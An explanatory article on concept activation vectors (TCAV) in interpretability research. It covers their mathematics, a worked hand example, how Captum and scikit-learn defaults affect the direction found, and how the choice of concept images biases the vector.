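# Building a concept activation vector from concept images and random images

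## What is a concept activation vector?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that represents a concept a person can name and illustrate, such as "striped". Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use CAVs to find out whether a network's predictions depend on a concept, such as whether an image classifier labels a picture "zebra" partly because of the stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning a year later.

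The user defines a concept by example. For "striped", she collects pictures of striped things (the concept set) and arbitrary pictures (the random set), runs both through the network, and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the network's internal responses to the two sets. The CAV is derived from this classifier. Training the classifier doesn't change the network, and "striped" need not be one of the labels in the network's training data.

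### Layers, activations and the normal to a hyperplane

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a number, called a class score or logit, for each class it can recognize, such as zebra, cab or fire engine. It computes these scores through a sequence of layers, each of which takes the list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write the whole network as a composition, $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, which can be split after any layer $l$. The first part turns a picture into the output of layer $l$, and the second part turns that output into class scores. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a vector in the space of layer $l$'s outputs.

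The activations are the numbers that layer $l$ outputs for one picture, written as one vector. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, a layer's output is a grid with several channels at each position, and Kim and colleagues flatten it into a vector of width × height × channels entries. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the layer sizes of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Near the top, it has a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers, so each picture corresponds to a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. Angles, distances and flat boundaries work in this space just as they do on a sheet of paper, although nobody can visualise it.

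Suppose that the points for striped pictures lie mostly in one region of the space and the points for random pictures in another. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. It gives every activation vector $a$ the score $w \cdot a + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per dimension and $b$ is a constant. The dot product $w \cdot a$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive score means "striped" and a negative one "not striped". The points that score zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. The weight vector $w$ is a normal vector of the hyperplane, meaning that it is perpendicular to it. The CAV, $v$, is $w$ divided by its own length, so it is a normal vector of length one.

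The normal vector $v$ can be read as pointing "towards striped" because shifting an activation vector along $v$ raises the classifier's score more than any other shift of the same length. A shift parallel to the hyperplane leaves the score unchanged. If $w = (3, 4)$, the length of $w$ is 5 and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. One unit step along $v$ then adds 5 to the score, while one unit step along the first axis adds 3. The sign of $v$ depends on the labelling, and $v$ points to the concept images' side of the hyperplane because the user marks them as the positive class.

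However, the normal $w$ is the direction in which the *classifier's* score for "striped" rises fastest, and the classifier will use anything that separates the two sets of pictures. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, grass also helps separate the sets, and $w$ will point partly towards grass. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that CAVs from linear classifiers often reach high classification accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. So it is only a hypothesis that $w$ points towards "striped", and measuring the classifier's accuracy doesn't test it.

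### The problem behind the method

A network's state is a vector whose entries correspond to pixels and neurons, while people think in terms of concepts such as stripes, wheels and faces. Kim and colleagues treat these as two vector spaces, $E_m$ for the machine and $E_h$ for the human, and describe an interpretation as a function from $E_m$ to $E_h$. A concept activation vector (CAV) provides a small part of such a function by giving one direction in $E_m$ for one concept in $E_h$. Kim and colleagues concede that no interpretation of this kind will cover every human concept.

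The usual tool for image models at the time was the saliency map, a heat map that shows how strongly the class score responds to a change in each pixel. Kim and colleagues object that a saliency map explains only one picture, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. If the ears are bright in one map of a cat and dim in another, it is unclear how much ears matter to the class "cat". They also object that the user cannot choose which concept the map is about. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that some concepts have no location. The overall brightness of a photograph, for example, does not belong to any particular set of pixels.

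To support this complaint with data, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each one relied on the image or the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the model. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Scores computed from CAVs closely tracked the estimates from the caption-free test. The experiment is decent evidence against using saliency maps to judge by eye which concepts a network relies on, at least for the two kinds of map tested. It is weaker as a comparison of the two methods, because it compares people's impressions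 of the maps with the raw numbers from the CAVs.

The idea that a straight direction might be enough came from earlier work by Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the output of each layer of a network to predict the network's own classes. The probes measure each layer without affecting the network. On ResNet-50, probe error fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the last layer they list, decreasing at almost every step. So linear boundaries can separate meaningful categories in the middle layers of a network, and they generally do so better in later layers. Alain and Bengio also noted that probes could be trained on other labels. A CAV is such a probe, except that the user keeps its direction as well as its accuracy.

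Kim and colleagues also cite research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris", as if a single direction represented "capital of". There was also some reason to prefer directions to single neurons. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes work in which a weighted combination of a network's filters represented a concept better than any one filter did.

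A concept may not have a direction. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered pairs of traffic scenes that differ in one respect and trained linear probes on small models that take both images and text. From the middle layers of the image encoder onwards, the probes could tell whether an object was present. But they found no explicit direction for the way an object faced anywhere in the six models. Janizek and colleagues also had trouble with spatial concepts. Their CAV-based scores matched the measured effect of a concept for six pairs of features, such as red and green, but failed for the two pairs that concerned position in the image. A linear classifier will still return a normal vector in these cases, but the vector won't mean much.

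### From a direction to a score

Having a direction for "striped" does not yet show that the network makes any use of it. For that, Kim and colleagues nudge the activations along the CAV and look at the class score. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network above the cut, which turns activations into the score for class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at picture $x$ is

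$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score changes with each activation, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Its dot product with the unit CAV is the sensitivity, the rate at which the score changes when the activations move along the CAV. *Detecting Concepts*, Li's textbook chapter on the method, explains that the sign of the sensitivity depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. With the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ from before, a zebra picture whose gradient is $(2, -0.5)$ has a sensitivity of $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$, so a small step towards "striped" raises its zebra score. Another zebra picture with gradient $(-1, 0.5)$ has a sensitivity of $-0.2$.

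One picture is still one picture, which was the complaint about saliency maps. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") therefore runs over a whole class. It is the fraction of the class's pictures whose conceptual sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0 \right],$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the pictures with label $k$, and the bracket counts 1 for a picture with positive sensitivity and 0 for any other. If 40 of 50 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.8. The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept with a minuscule positive effect on every zebra would get a perfect 1.0. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that takes the sizes into account. A vector trained on two meaningless sets of pictures yields a TCAV score as well, which is why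 they add a significance test over many repeated runs.

The accuracy with which a classifier detects a concept in a layer is not a measure of how sensitive the output is to that concept. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) shows this with two systems that grade spoken English. In the system that hears the audio, a linear classifier identified the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy, where chance is 50%, but the CAV was almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient of the grade, so a small step along it would barely change the grade. In the system that reads only transcripts, a classifier for Dutch speakers was only 66% accurate at one layer, yet the grade was quite sensitive to the CAV there. This sensitivity is not necessarily unfair, since human examiners also gave Dutch speakers higher marks.

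### What people use the vectors for

Testing for sensitivity remains a main use of CAVs, and some of the clearer examples come from medicine. Janizek and colleagues examined a model that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant, and found that directions labelled "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (kinds of bleeding under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant". The pictures furthest along these directions showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. When the researchers drew such marks on pictures of skin, the model's output changed as they had predicted. Once a user has found a spurious feature like this, the CAV can help to remove it. Delzer and Bender describe a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, one of which inserts an extra step at the cut. This step moves every activation vector along the CAV until its component in that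 direction equals the average for clean images. Because the step treats all pictures alike, it can also damage features that the model legitimately needs if their directions overlap with the CAV. The remaining use is steering, which means adding the vector to a running model's activations, or subtracting it, to change the output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, subtracted a toxicity CAV from the language model Llama-2-7b-chat and cut its average toxicity score on 1,000 very toxic prompts from 0.18 to 0.09. On the version of the model without chat training, the best result was a smaller drop, from 0.41 to 0.35. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that steering is also a test, because if pushing along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction helps cause it.

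### The choices a user has to make

Different ways of building a CAV for "striped" give different vectors. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies, that CAV-based scores can shift substantially after small changes to the concept's example images, and that neighbouring layers of one network often give inconsistent scores. Anyone who builds a CAV has to settle the following questions, knowingly or by default.

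- Which images should represent the concept? The word "striped" plays no part in the computation, so anything else the pictures have in common can enter the vector.
- Which images should serve as the random set? The normal marks a difference between two sets, and it changes when either of them does.
- From which layer should the activations come?
- Which classifier should supply the direction, if any? *ConEx* (2026), for example, trains none and subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the concept images.
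- How many random images, and how many repeated runs? A fresh draw of images gives a somewhat different vector, and *α-TCAV* (2026) accordingly treats a CAV as a random quantity with a variance of its own.
- How can one tell whether the finished vector represents the concept? In the skin-lesion study the label said "Purpura/Petechiae" and the vector tracked ink, which came to light only because the authors looked at the pictures.

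## How is the vector computed, step by step?

In pseudocode, the procedure for computing a CAV runs as follows:

```
for image in concept_set + random_set:
    grid = lower_layers(preprocess(image))      # width x height x channels
    A.append(flatten(grid))                     # or average over positions
    y.append(+1 if image in concept_set else -1)

A_train, y_train, A_test, y_test = split(A, y)  # hold some images out
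w, b = fit_linear_classifier(A_train, y_train)
accuracy = share of A_test with sign(A_test · w + b) == y_test
v = w / length(w)                               # the CAV
```

Several of these lines involve a convention or setting that changes the vector, and software packages differ on them. The running example is *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial from Captum, Meta's open-source library for interpreting PyTorch models. The tutorial builds a CAV for "striped" in GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

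### From pictures to activation vectors

The tutorial's concept set is 120 striped textures from Broden, a collection of pictures with concept labels. Each random set is 120 pictures drawn uniformly from ImageNet. The random pictures must not overlap with the concept set or the 50 zebra pictures on which the tutorial later measures sensitivity. Smaller sets are common. Kim and colleagues describe experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine, and the University of Würzburg's *lecture 9* gives 20 concept images and 20 random images as typical.

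Each picture then needs the preprocessing that the network expects. For GoogLeNet, the tutorial resizes the picture to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224 pixels and rescales each colour channel with fixed constants. For red, it subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229, so a red value of 0.5 becomes about 0.07. Both sets need the same preprocessing, because the classifier can easily separate them by any difference in it. Checking the cropped pictures also helps, because the crop may remove a concept that appears only near the edge of a photograph. The tutorial also switches the network to evaluation mode, which turns off the parts that behave differently during training.

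The user now runs the network up to the chosen layer and stores the output, so that she can reuse the activations of a random set for many concepts. Captum also saves finished CAVs to disk under the model's identifier, the concepts' identification numbers and the layer's name, and by default it loads a saved CAV if it finds one. If she replaces the pictures in her "striped" folder but keeps the concept's old number, she will get the old vector unless she forces retraining. The same happens if she examines a second network under the first one's identifier.

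Like Kim and colleagues, Captum flattens a convolutional layer's output grid, so each combination of position and channel gets its own dimension. The alternative is average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. In the ResNet-50 layer described earlier, pooling cuts the 100,352 numbers per picture to 2,048.

Take a layer with one channel and a 2 × 2 grid, and suppose that the channel responds to stripes. A picture with stripes in the top left corner might give $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and one with stripes in the bottom right corner $(0, 0, 0, 4)$. Flattened, these are two quite different points. After pooling, both are the single number 1. More generally, if $a_p$ is the list of channel values at position $p$ and there are $P$ positions, a classifier on pooled activations computes

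$$w \cdot \left( \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} a_p \right) + b \;=\; \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{w}{P} \cdot a_p + b .$$

The right-hand side is a classifier on the flattened activations, restricted by pooling to have the same weights at every position. To compare a pooled CAV with a gradient at the unpooled layer, the user can copy $w$ to every position and rescale the result to length one. Unlike a pooled CAV, a flattened CAV can represent "stripes on the left", and it may do so even when the user doesn't want it to. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites a study by Nicolson and colleagues in which the direction learned for a concept could vary with the concept's place in the image.

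### Fitting the classifier

The user labels the concept images $+1$ and the random images $-1$ and sets some of both aside to measure held-out accuracy. Captum shuffles all the images together and holds out 33%. With 120 images in each set, that leaves 161 for training and 79 for testing. Captum does not fix how many test images come from each set, so they may include somewhat more concept images than random ones, or the reverse.

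The classifier's weights $w$ and intercept $b$ are the values that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, s_i) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad s_i = w \cdot a_i + b ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation vector of training image $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $s_i$ is its score. The first term is the average loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on the training images. The second term is the L2 penalty. It grows with the squared length of $w$, and the user sets its strength, $\alpha$.

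Linear classifiers commonly use one of two losses. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y_i s_i)$, is zero when an image is on the correct side with a score of magnitude at least 1, and it grows linearly as $y_i s_i$ falls below 1. A linear classifier with this loss and an L2 penalty is a linear support vector machine (SVM). The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y_i s_i})$, gives logistic regression. For a striped image with a score of 0.6, the hinge loss is 0.4 and the logistic loss is 0.44. At a score of 3, the hinge loss is 0 but the logistic loss is still 0.05, so under logistic regression even easily classified images slightly influence the direction.

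Besides guarding against extreme weights, the penalty helps determine which separating hyperplane the classifier uses. With 161 points in a space of 100,352 dimensions, there are almost always infinitely many hyperplanes that separate the two sets perfectly, even with random labels, so accuracy on the training images is uninformative. Without a penalty, the hinge loss is zero for all of these hyperplanes once the weights are large enough, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it never reaches a minimum. The penalty is lower for smaller weights. Because the gap between the points that score $+1$ and those that score $-1$ has width $2 / \lVert w \rVert$, the smallest weights that still separate the sets give the widest gap, and the resulting classifier is called the maximum-margin classifier.

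When one set is much larger than the other, it dominates the average loss. Labroo and colleagues had 135 Dutch speakers and 1,522 others, so they combined the hinge loss with balanced class weights, which count each example from the smaller group more heavily. In logistic regression, the intercept absorbs part of the imbalance. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse a random set that grows without limit while the concept set stays fixed. In their model, the intercept falls towards minus infinity, and they assume the weights converge to a fixed vector. The CAV leaves out the intercept, so this drift need not affect it.

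### An example by hand

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. Three concept images have activations $(3,2)$, $(4,2)$ and $(4,3)$, and three random images have $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

The two sets come closest to each other at $(3,2)$ and $(1,1)$. The widest gap between them is perpendicular to the line that joins these two points, so $w$ must point along their difference, $(2,1)$. Write $w = k(2,1)$. The scores of the two closest points should be $+1$ and $-1$, which gives $8k + b = 1$ and $3k + b = -1$. Hence $k = 0.4$ and $b = -2.2$, and the weights are

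$$w = (0.8,\ 0.4), \qquad b = -2.2 .$$

The concept images score 1, 1.8 and 2.2, and the random images score $-1.8$, $-1.4$ and $-1$, so every hinge loss is zero. The boundary is the line where $0.8x + 0.4y = 2.2$, or $2x + y = 5.5$. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.16} = 0.894$, and dividing by it gives the CAV:

$$v = (0.894,\ 0.447) .$$

The weights also equal $0.4 \cdot (3,2) - 0.4 \cdot (1,1)$. Only two of the six pictures appear in this sum, and a small change to any of the other four would not change the CAV. With many more dimensions the sum has more terms, but under either loss the best $w$ is still a weighted sum of the training activations, with plus signs for concept images and minus signs for random images. The tutorial's CAV therefore combines at most 161 activation vectors. A feature of the network that does not vary across those pictures can contribute little to it, except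 by accident.

Now take a new picture with activations $(3,1)$. Its score is $2.4 + 0.4 - 2.2 = 0.6$, so the classifier puts it on the concept side. Dividing the score by the length of $w$ gives its distance from the boundary, 0.67. If the gradient of the class score at this picture is $(0.5, -0.2)$, the conceptual sensitivity is

$$(0.5 \times 0.894) + (-0.2 \times 0.447) = 0.447 - 0.089 \approx 0.36 .$$

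The classifier's score depends on where the picture's activations lie relative to the boundary, while the sensitivity depends on how the rest of the network's output changes when those activations move in the direction $v$.

### Sign and length

If the user labels the random images $+1$ and the concept images $-1$ by mistake, the weights become $(-0.8, -0.4)$ and the intercept becomes $2.2$. The boundary is still $2x + y = 5.5$ and the accuracy is unchanged, so the classifier's performance doesn't reveal the mistake. But the CAV is now $(-0.894, -0.447)$ and the sensitivity is $-0.36$. For a whole class, a TCAV score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. To check for this mistake, the user can project the images onto the CAV. The concept images should have a higher average projection than the random images.

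The mistake is easy to make with scikit-learn, the Python library that supplies the classifier in most CAV software. For two classes, its weights point towards the class with the *larger* label. Captum uses the concepts' identification numbers as labels, and in the tutorial "striped" has number 0 and the first random set has number 3, so the fitted weights point towards "random". Captum therefore returns two rows, $-w$ for the first class and $w$ for the second, so the tutorial's results come in mirrored pairs. At the layer inception4c, the average sensitivity is 1.7528 for "striped" and $-1.7528$ for "random", and with another random set the TCAV scores are 0.98 and 0.02. The second bar in each pair only restates the first, although the tutorial presents its bar chart as a contrast between a concept the network is sensitive to and one it isn't. A real baseline requires a random CAV, which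 the tutorial computes further down.

The length of the vector is also a matter of convention. Captum multiplies the gradient by the raw weights instead of the unit CAV, which would give 0.32 instead of 0.36 in the hand example. The sign is the same, so the TCAV score doesn't change, but the size of the sensitivity does. At inception4d, the tutorial's average sensitivity to "striped" is 2.20 against one random set and 1.08 against another, and some or all of the difference may come from the lengths of the two weight vectors. Rescaling the weights to unit length before comparing runs removes this effect. Captum's documentation describes the average sensitivity, which it calls "magnitude", as a ratio that always lies between 0 and 1, but the code computes a plain average.

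PyTorch Concepts' *torch concepts.nn.CAVEmbeddingToConcept* documents dividing both the CAV and the intercept by the CAV's length, so that the CAV has length one and the classifier's output is the signed distance from the boundary, such as the 0.67 above. For studies that compare several layers, Labroo and colleagues also multiply the unit vector by the average length of the layer's activation vectors, so that a step along the CAV has a size typical of that layer.

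### What the penalty and feature scaling do to the direction

The strength of the penalty affects the direction of $w$ as well as its length. In the hand example, the objective with the hinge loss has the maximum-margin solution for every $\alpha$ up to 0.417. Above 3.83, the penalty keeps the weights so small that all six scores lie between $-1$ and $+1$. Every image then pulls on $w$ with the same force, and the minimum satisfies

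$$\alpha w = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i a_i .$$

With three images in each set, the right-hand side is half the difference of means. The CAV is then $(0.874, 0.486)$, the direction from the average random image to the average concept image. Between the two values of $\alpha$, some images have full weight, while others have partial or no weight. Logistic regression has the same two extremes but approaches them gradually.

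Changing $\alpha$ alone can therefore change which estimator the user gets. The two directions are only 2.5 degrees apart in this example, but we can't infer the angle in a real layer from six points in a plane. In a real layer, as in this example, whether a given $\alpha$ is "strong" or "weak" depends on the size of the activations. If all the activations in the example were ten times smaller, the two thresholds would be a hundred times smaller, about 0.004 and 0.04. Captum's default $\alpha$ of 0.01 would then fall between them, although it gives the maximum-margin solution for the original activations. A user who applies one default to several layers may therefore be using a different estimator in each.

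Feature scaling has a larger effect here. It is common in machine learning to standardise the inputs of a classifier, that is, to subtract the mean of each dimension and divide by its standard deviation. The classifier's weights $w'$ then apply to the standardised numbers. To get back to the space of the activations, where the gradient lives, the user has to divide each weight by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its dimension:

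$$w_j = \frac{w'_j}{\sigma_j} .$$

Even with this correction, the direction differs from the one the user would have found on the raw activations, because standardising changes distances, and both the margin and the penalty depend on them. In the hand example, the standard deviations are 1.57 and 0.96. The maximum-margin classifier on the standardised data, converted back to the original units, gives the CAV $(0.596, 0.803)$, and the sensitivity of the new picture falls from 0.36 to 0.14. If the user had instead multiplied the second activation by ten before fitting, the converted CAV would be $(0.020, 1.000)$ and the sensitivity would be $-0.19$. The pictures, labels and network are the same in all three cases, and all three classifiers separate the training images perfectly.

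It is hard to say in general which version is right. On raw activations, the penalty favours dimensions with a large spread, because a small weight on such a dimension already separates the sets widely. That is sensible if the network relies more on its large activations. Standardising gives every dimension the same spread, including ones that barely vary and may carry mostly noise. Captum's linear models have an option to normalise their inputs, which is off by default. When it is on, the function that returns the weights gives $w'$, without the conversion.

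### Software defaults

Captum's default classifier is scikit-learn's SGDClassifier, which minimises the objective above by stochastic gradient descent. Captum sets $\alpha$ to 0.01, the maximum number of passes through the training images to 1,000 and the stopping tolerance to 0.001. It otherwise uses scikit-learn's defaults, including the hinge loss and the L2 penalty. Captum does not specify how many images to use.

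Stochastic gradient descent uses one training image at a time. At each step it shrinks $w$ slightly, because of the penalty, and if the image's hinge loss is above zero, it also adds a small multiple of $y_i a_i$. The solver stops early if the training loss doesn't improve by more than the tolerance for several passes in a row. OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments, lists the default step size as $1 / (\alpha (t + t_0))$, where $t$ counts the steps and $t_0$ is set by a rule of thumb. Raising $\alpha$ therefore both strengthens the penalty and shortens the steps. The order of the images is random, and so is Captum's split into training and test images, so two fits to the same 240 pictures can give slightly different vectors unless the user fixes the random seeds.

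Other packages differ in the classifier they fit and the share of images they hold out. DEEL's Xplique library also uses stochastic gradient descent with the hinge loss, but holds out 20% of the images. It offers a second, slower SVM solver. Critical Data's *CAV API*, a tool for finding shortcuts in models, defaults to logistic regression, holds out 20% and requires at least 20 examples per set. PyTorch Concepts also uses logistic regression. DetoxAI fits a linear SVM by default and offers three alternatives, including a CAV computed from means.

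Scikit-learn's logistic regression sets the penalty through a constant $C$, and a larger $C$ means a *weaker* penalty. In terms of $C$, $\alpha = 1/(nC)$. Scikit-learn applies a penalty by default, with $C = 1$, which the University of Würzburg's lecture calls "not much". For 161 training images, this default corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.006, a somewhat weaker penalty than Captum's default but of the same order of magnitude.

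Published accounts conflict on which classifier the original TensorFlow code by Kim and colleagues uses by default. In describing the method, Kim and colleagues specify only a binary linear classifier. *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) attributes to them a choice of SVMs, ridge regression or the LASSO, the last two being linear regressions with different penalties. Wenkmann and Garreau contradict themselves, first stating that the original implementation defaults to SGDClassifier with the hinge loss, and later that the default implementation fits a logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

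The first of their two statements is more likely to be right. In Kim and colleagues' instructions for the code, the example call passes a list named "alphas". In scikit-learn, alpha is the penalty parameter of SGDClassifier, whereas logistic regression uses $C$. Wenkmann and Garreau also describe logistic regression as "available" in the official repository, which would fit if users have to select it. This evidence is indirect, though, and defaults can change between versions. To reproduce a published CAV, a user should check which classifier is used in the version of the code that produced it. Anyone who publishes a CAV should state the loss, the value of $\alpha$ or $C$, and whether they scaled the activations.

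## Which images should represent the concept?

A CAV can reflect anything that the concept images share. Kim and colleagues trained one CAV on ImageNet pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures most similar to the CAV showed pinstripes, which may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties.

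A simple model shows how such extras get into the vector. Assume that each feature $j$ of a picture (stripes, grass, an animal) adds a fixed vector $u_j$ to the layer's activations. Let $p_j$ be the share of concept images that contain the feature and $q_j$ the share of random images that do. The difference of means is then

$$\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\, u_j .$$

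Suppose stripes appear in 100% of the concept images and 5% of the random images, grass in 50% and 10%, and animals in 60% and 40%. Weighting each feature by its difference in frequency gives 0.95 for stripes, 0.4 for grass and 0.2 for animals. If the three vectors $u_j$ are perpendicular and equally long, the CAV is 25 degrees from the stripes direction. Twenty more such features with a difference of 0.2 each would widen the angle to 46 degrees, and someone looking through the images might not notice any of them. A trained classifier weights the features differently, but it also uses differences in frequency between the two sets.

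The user's choice of images determines the frequencies $p_j$ and $q_j$ but does not affect the vectors $u_j$, which the network learned in training.

### Where the images come from

A search engine is the quickest source of concept images, but its results tend to share other features besides the concept. For example, a search for "striped" may return mostly shirts and zebras.

Labelled datasets are the usual alternative. Broden, the most common one, combines four older collections and has labels for over 1,190 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours, scenes and textures. A label guarantees that the concept is in the picture, but the picture may also show other things. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compared CAVs for many concepts in a network trained on ImageNet. The three most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge".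 The similarity to "hedge" makes sense because many of the hedge pictures show a hedge beside a path or road.

If the dataset labels everything in a picture, the user can check in advance whether roads are more common in the hedge pictures than in the random ones, and swap pictures until the two rates are similar. But labels of what a picture contains don't cover every difference between the sets. For example, the Captum tutorial contrasts striped textures with ordinary ImageNet photographs. To the extent that the textures are close-ups of surfaces, "close-up" separates the two sets about as well as "striped" does.

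Some concepts have no labelled dataset. For a network that detects melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues labelled rulers, dark corners and dark borders by hand. They wrote a definition for each concept. "Dark corners", for instance, meant that a circular aperture had left the corners of the picture black. For "anemone", they used ImageNet test pictures of the class "anemone fish", which is convenient, but many of those pictures probably show a fish as well as an anemone.

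Cropping the images removes the concept's surroundings. *ConEx* uses a segmentation model to find the region of a picture that matches a phrase such as "yellow beak", and builds the CAV from these regions alone. But a convolutional network takes a full rectangle as input. If the user fills the rest with black, every concept image has a sharp edge around the region, and the CAV can pick up this edge as part of the concept. *ConEx* therefore masks the irrelevant positions again at every layer, and at the first layer it fills the pixels just outside the region with the average of their neighbours. In a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of patches, it averages the activations of the patches that overlap the region.

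There is some evidence that cropping the concept images helps. When *ConEx* replaced its CAVs with ones built from full images, following an earlier method called Visual-TCAV, the resulting heat maps got worse at marking the pixels that drive the network's prediction. One score fell from 59.2 to 57.0, where higher is better, and another rose from 8.3 to 10.6, where lower is better. But the replacement changed more than the cropping, and the scores measure the heat maps, not the vectors. *ConEx* also reports a direct comparison, in which CAVs from segments were "decisively superior" to those from full images. Still, cropping can only separate things that occupy different pixels, so it can remove the grass around a zebra but can't separate the stripes from the horse-like body.

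Generated images give the most control. With a renderer, the user can draw red objects in every shape, size and position, so that colour is the only thing they share. The paired traffic scenes mentioned earlier give even more control, because subtracting one scene's activations from its partner's cancels out everything except the one difference between them. However, rendered pictures may look unlike any of the network's training images. Nicolson and colleagues avoided this problem in their synthetic experiments by training the networks on rendered pictures as well.

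### How many images are enough

Published concept sets are small, like the set of 30 search-engine pictures mentioned earlier. Wenkmann and Garreau put the Broden average at about 50 pictures per concept. Nicolson and colleagues used 70 for each skin-lesion concept, and *ConEx* uses 100 segments.

In a set this small, some features will be too common or too rare by chance. If one picture in ten shows a person, a set of 30 should contain three people, but it would not be unusual to find one or five. For the difference of means, the effect of such accidents on the vector is easy to write down. With $M$ concept images and $N$ random images, the total variance of the vector is

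$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the variances of the activations within each population of pictures, summed over all dimensions. Take $M = 50$, $N = 300$ and equal variances. Using an unlimited number of random images would cut the total by only 14%, while doubling the concept set would cut it by 43%. The advantage is smaller if random images vary more than concept images, as they probably do.

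The usual procedure doesn't show how much the vector depends on the choice of concept images. Each run draws a new random set but keeps the same concept images, so any incidental features of those images affect every run. Close agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that a different set of 50 striped images would have given the same vector.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the effect of the number of concept images, $M$, in an appendix. They drew concept sets of different sizes from one pool, kept the procedure for the random images fixed, and recomputed the CAV each time. With more concept images, both the CAV and the conceptual sensitivities generally varied less from draw to draw. This held for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, and also for models that take tables, text, or images combined with text. TCAV scores stabilized less smoothly, because a sensitivity close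 to zero can change sign after a tiny change in the vector.

These results don't yield a minimum size, and the authors give practical recommendations only on the random images and the number of runs. They also warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly. If half the hedges in the pool stand beside a road, drawing more of them only makes the road's contribution to the vector more stable. A user can check her set by splitting it in half at random and training a CAV on each half. If the two vectors differ a lot, she needs more images, but the pool may still be biased even if they agree.

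### One concept, two datasets

Comparing CAVs from two independent pools of images is a harder test. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison with ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), two Broden datasets with labels for objects and their parts. The network was a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, then trained one CAV per dataset for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling", "box" and "rock".

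All the classifiers had learned something, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random picture with the concept a higher score than a random picture without it. But the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and $-1$ for opposite ones. The average was 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the accompanying table, and either figure means an angle of about 85 degrees. Among five concepts picked at random, the similarity ranged from $-0.024$ for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling".

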